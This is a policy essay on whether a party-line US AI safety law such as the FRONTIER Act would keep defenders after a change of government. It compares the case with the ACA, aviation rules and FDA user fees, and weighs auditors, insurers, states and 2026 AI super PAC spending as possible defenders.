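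The opposing camp argues that much major policy has come from one party, and that a party offers things a loose coalition cannot, such as staff, money, friendly officials and a place on the agenda when it wins. They add that a proposal that offends nobody is easy to ignore. Some say that safety advocates belong on the left, because the left is already suspicious of large companies' motives. Critics answer that much of the left cares more about present harms, such as faked images, or doubts that AI is as powerful as its makers claim.

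The ACA supports the second camp on one point: a law passed by one party survived years of being unpopular. But the ACA gave people money and coverage. The consumer bureau, which is a closer match for AI regulation, has fared much worse under a hostile president.

People also disagree about how long the law needs to last. Those who expect dangerous AI within a few years might accept a law that the next government will probably gut, if the alternative is no law until it is too late, while people who expect the danger to build up over decades should care much more about Republican support. Before 2029, the sixty-vote rule and Trump's veto mean that advocates need Republican votes for almost anything they want from Congress, so the one-party strategy is mainly open to them in the states and as a plan for the next president.

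## Who would defend an AI safety law

If Democrats pass an AI safety law without Republican votes, the law will need defenders outside the party when Democrats eventually lose power. In 2017 the ACA had four kinds of support that mattered. Millions of people would have noticed losing their insurance, hospitals relied on the revenue, states received federal money, and the Congressional Budget Office had published a neutral estimate of the harm from repeal. The AI laws now under discussion would bring revenue to a few firms, but they would have almost nothing like the other three kinds of support.

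That is an inference from the text of the bills, since Congress has never tried to repeal an AI safety law. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from July 2026, is detailed enough to use as an example.

### The FRONTIER Act on the day of repeal

The bill covers AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties, each of which adds to the one before:

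- **Every developer of such a model** must publish a report on the risks of each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough.

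A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

Suppose a hacker copies a very large developer's newest model. Under the law, the company would have 72 hours to report the theft once it had good reason to believe the theft had happened. Its auditor would later check whether it had followed its own security plan, and its verifier would judge whether the plan had been adequate. If Congress had repealed the law a week earlier, the company could keep the theft secret unless some other law required a report, and nobody outside the company would then know what protection they had lost.

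In the table below, the middle column follows the bill and the right-hand column is inference.

| Group | What the bill does for it | What it would lose on the day of repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | They pay for audits, verifiers, registration and fines | A single national rule in place of several state ones |
| Auditors and verifiers | They earn fees | Customers who have to hire them |
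| State governments | They can receive reports and sue, but get no grants | Those rights, though they could write their own rules again |
| Insurers | They can read published audit summaries | Information that helps them set prices |
| The public | It faces a lower chance of disaster | Protection, with no visible change that day |

Developers would have a reason to oppose full repeal. They want the bill's limits on state rules about audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, and repeal could bring laws such as California's SB 53 back into force. But a hostile Congress could remove the bill's duties and keep its limits on state rules. Developers would probably support that change, and the result would resemble the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025.

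The sponsors could tie the override to the duties, so that states would regain their powers whenever federal audits stopped. A later Congress could delete that condition, but the condition would still deter a president from not enforcing the law. An earlier draft ended the override after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would have had to ask Congress to renew it, and safety advocates could have demanded something in return. Several safety groups opposed that draft anyway because they did not want to give up state laws at all.

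### Auditors and insurers

Auditors are the nearest equivalent to hospitals, because the law would create demand for their work. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer pays its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. Verifiers would have steadier work than auditors, because they must report at least every six months.

The market would be small, however. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If ten companies each spent $20 million a year on audits and verification, the firms providing them would earn $2 billion in a decade. Hospitals expected repeal of the ACA to cost them at least $165 billion. Hospitals are also large employers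 in almost every congressional district, while AI auditors would probably cluster in a few cities.

Regulating only a small number of companies has the advantage of giving most other companies no reason to oppose the law. Businesses united against the regulations of the early 1970s because those regulations affected many industries at once.

Insurers have far more money than auditors, but many are moving to limit their coverage of AI, and an insurer that excludes a risk has little reason to defend a law that reduces it. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit what they owe on AI claims, S&P Global reports. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American insurance policies introduced an exclusion for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen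 2026) proposes four government measures to reverse the trend.

A few firms are moving the other way. Reinsurance News describes a policy from Armilla, backed by Lloyd's of London, that covers losses caused by the behaviour of AI models. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched with $15 million from investors to combine insurance with audits and certificates. A company like this would gain if the law made audits normal.

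Older insurers may also have more at stake than they realise. More than 90 per cent of their exposure to AI agents may come from ordinary policies written without AI in mind, according to a study that Rosanes describes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC, which produced the study, sells insurance designed for AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

But the disasters that the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent may be too large to insure. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned potential shareholders a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Insurers are therefore more likely to defend rules on everyday AI failures. Sponsors could give them a bigger stake by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which would bring insurers new customers, much as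 the ACA did. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such requirement.

### States and security agencies

Republican governors defended the Medicaid expansion partly because it brought their states federal money, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no grants to states. Dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers when they fought the ban on state AI laws, and the act would take some of those powers away. Some states might therefore welcome the act's repeal.

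Security agencies would presumably value reports of stolen models, because a foreign government could be the thief. But the bill would also limit agencies' power, because the federal government could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary. Agencies also use AI and may not want limits on it. The Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. That dispute was over a company's rules, so it is only indirect evidence of how the department would treat a safety law.

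### The developers' split and the money of 2026

AI developers have disagreed about safety laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic, which had won some amendments, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 a year later. Large developers now publish safety plans under SB 53, so similar federal duties would add little to their costs.

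Airline deregulation lasted because the surviving airlines had rebuilt their businesses around it. AI developers that have already paid to comply with a safety law may likewise feel less need to repeal it. But dropping a safety plan and a compliance team would cost them much less than rebuilding again would have cost the airlines.

The same split appeared in the 2026 elections, when AI-focused super PACs became major spenders. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the AI-focused ones spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker, which puts the total at $72.3 million. Of that, committees that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, and committees on the industry's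 side, which want light regulation, spent $27.9 million.

| Committees | Main backers | General election results, from Gage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state ones | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Lost all three races that Gage counts as competitive, but won in safe seats and one Florida district |
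| Public First, which wants binding safety rules | Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Its Democrats won, but four of its five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which attack candidates close to the industry | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

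Both networks then became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

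Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how the cryptocurrency industry's main committee improved its record by giving small sums to candidates who were bound to win. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The perfect record of the groups attacking the AI industry is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of their ten targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

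Still, Hashim expects lawmakers to be less afraid of the industry's committees after these defeats, which seems right for the next year or two. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and has promised to return in 2028.

The defeat of the Republicans Public First backed is the most worrying result for a party-line law, because such a law most needs supporters in the other party. Safety advocates also rely heavily on one company, Anthropic. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, and Sledge reports that the company stipulated that its money could not go to elections. If Anthropic changed its mind about regulation, an AI safety law could lose its richest defender.

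### Unions, parents and opponents of data centres

Other groups have many more members than AI companies have employees. Two teachers' unions help fund Guardrails Alliance. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states in November 2026. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more of them named other concerns, such as the cost of living.

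These groups are much less certain to defend safety tests for frontier models. Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that unions and child-safety groups joined the fight against a ban on state AI laws because the ban threatened the rule each group cared about most. A union worried about jobs has no special reason to support a clause on catastrophic risk when it could ask for a law on jobs. If the industry objected to the safety clause, the groups backing it might give it up to save the rest of the bill.

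The text of the FRONTIER Act supports Leicht's argument. The bill leaves state laws protecting children in place, so parents' groups would lose nothing specific if Congress repealed it. Residents who object to a data centre would lose nothing either, because the bill regulates models and does not restrict where companies build.

Before the midterms, Leicht expected industry money to scare lawmakers away from safety groups. That now looks less likely, but the point about what each group wants does not depend on that forecast.

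Sponsors could write a law that gives these groups something to lose. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan covering both public safety and child protection. A parents' group might defend that requirement, and the same inspectors could check both parts of the plan. Opponents could still try to repeal only one part.

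### Defending against a disaster that does not happen

The main objection to this is that nobody can identify the people a successful safety law saved, so no group of survivors will form to defend it. If years pass without a disaster, voters may conclude that the law was unnecessary, even if it prevented one.

Aviation shows that a safety rule can have determined defenders. In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The victims' families campaigned for stricter rules, and in 2010 Congress passed a law that raised the flying experience most new co-pilots need from 250 hours to 1,500. Regional airlines later tried to loosen the requirement. The families and the largest pilots' union opposed this, and Congress kept the 1,500-hour requirement when it renewed the aviation laws in 2024. The rule had defenders only because people had already died, and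 it would be terrible for an AI law to gain defenders the same way.

Drug companies have defended their own regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. They have paid for much of the agency's work on new medicines since 1992, and Congress has repeatedly renewed the fees with support from both parties. When a Texas judge suspended the approval of the abortion pill mifepristone in 2023, hundreds of drug and biotechnology executives signed a letter defending the agency's authority. Approval is valuable to drug companies because it lets them sell their products without competition from untested ones.

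The FRONTIER Act offers developers no such benefit, since they could release models without permission. Under the stronger law that Hashim expects, companies with approved models might defend the system because it kept competitors out. But a licensing law would be harder to pass, so Scheffler's tradeoff between enacting a law and entrenching it applies here too.

Smaller incidents could make the danger visible before a disaster does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would give Congress a yearly summary of incidents, starting by January 2028. Defenders of the law could cite a rising number of stolen or uncontrollable models. But the summary would not name companies or show what the law had prevented. A low number might mean that the law was working, but opponents could say it showed the law was not needed.

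Asterisk suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own scientific advice from 1972 until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. Its experts could at least publish a neutral estimate of what repealing an AI safety law would do to AI risk. That would be the closest equivalent to the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of lost insurance, though not a very close one. The office would also need defenders of its own, since Congress could defund it again.

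Sponsors could also add benefits that people would notice, such as grants to states, compensation for victims or protection for workers. The FRONTIER Act came from a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which included protection for whistleblowers and a section on federal resources. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists neither, perhaps because a narrower bill was easier to pass.

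This approach may have a limit. Congress kept the ACA payments that people valued and removed taxes and penalties that they disliked, so it could also keep an AI law's grants and abolish its audits. A benefit would protect the audits only if it depended on them. Grants for state inspectors who check developers' safety plans might work, because the inspectors would lose their jobs if Congress abolished the plans. But grants would also make part of the law a budget matter, which Congress could repeal through reconciliation.

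### Defenders with their own interests

A group that defends a law for its own reasons may defend the wrong parts of it. Both pilots in the Buffalo crash had flown more than 1,500 hours, so the new 1,500-hour requirement probably would not have prevented the accident. But it does make pilots scarcer, which helps the union's members in pay negotiations. Airlines have made this argument for years, though they have their own interest in lower pilot pay.

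AI auditors could likewise oppose replacing their yearly reports with something better, such as continuous monitoring or government tests. They might also be lenient with the few companies able to hire them. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on this every year. An auditor and a developer could not hold financial interests in each other, though this ban might not cover personal investments. AIUC's early backers, for instance, include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

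Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* describes a different danger. If an agency exists to prevent AI catastrophes and few occur, its staff will look for other things for the agency to do, and professions that feel threatened by AI will propose some. In the article's example, teachers' unions press the agency to investigate models that parents use for homeschooling. The agency gains staff and wider powers by helping the unions, and people lose useful products.

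The article's scenario is hypothetical, but teachers' unions have since begun paying for AI campaigns. The scenario also shows a risk in relying on unions to protect a safety law, since they could use the same influence to redirect it. A narrow legal definition of catastrophic risk would help to prevent this, but it would also give unions less reason to care about the law.

Another drawback of entrenchment is that a law that is hard to repeal is usually hard to correct. For example, if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so closing the gap would take a new act of Congress. Other parts of the bill are more flexible. The under secretary would have to review the requirements for safety plans every year, and could revoke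 a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete.

Flexibility also helps opponents, because an official who can update a standard can weaken it. Under the U.S. House text, the duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier. A president who opposed the law could try to keep this duty from starting by having the under secretary license nobody. The yearly audits are safer because they begin on a fixed date.

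State attorneys general could sue developers under the bill, which might make up for a passive federal government. They have continued some cases since the consumer bureau stopped most of its work. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A hostile administration could therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Sponsors could guard against this by letting the state continue unless a judge found the federal case adequate.

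Asterisk recommends spreading authority for similar reasons. It supports a bill that would let whistleblowers go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided their case within 180 days. It concedes that more independent enforcers can also slow down a president with good policies. That drawback seems acceptable for a law that may be under unfriendly presidents half the time.

### How long the law would have

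A party-line AI law probably can't pass before 2029. The table compares its timetable with the ACA's, assuming the AI law passes in April 2029 with the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and officials meet them.

| | ACA | Party-line AI law |
|---|---|---|
| President signs it | March 2010 | April 2029 |
| Main provisions begin | January 2014 | April 2030 for audits, about October 2030 for verifiers |
| Opponents could first win full control | January 2013 | January 2033 |
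| Opponents did win full control | January 2017 | Unknown |

The AI law would have a clear advantage in timing. If Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate in 2012, they could have repealed the ACA before most people had received anything from it. The AI law's audits would have been running for almost three years by January 2033, about as long as the ACA's main benefits had by 2017. Its sponsors could start the audits even sooner, because they would have no large subsidies to delay to keep the cost estimate down.

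But people would probably be much less attached to an AI law after three years of audits than they were to the ACA after three years of insurance. The ACA had millions of new customers in its first year, while the AI law would have a few auditing firms and some compliance staff. If the president who signed it won a second term, the law would have almost eight years before opponents could take full control of government. By then, auditors, insurers and business customers might treat the law's reports as a normal part of buying AI, which is perhaps the most realistic way for it to gain defenders.

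A bipartisan law could pass in 2027 if Trump signed it, but his appointees would carry it out in its early years. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would choose the under secretary who writes the rules and licenses the first verifiers. If the bill became law in April 2027, very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until about October 2028, even if every deadline were met. A delay of only a few months would push that requirement into the next president's term.
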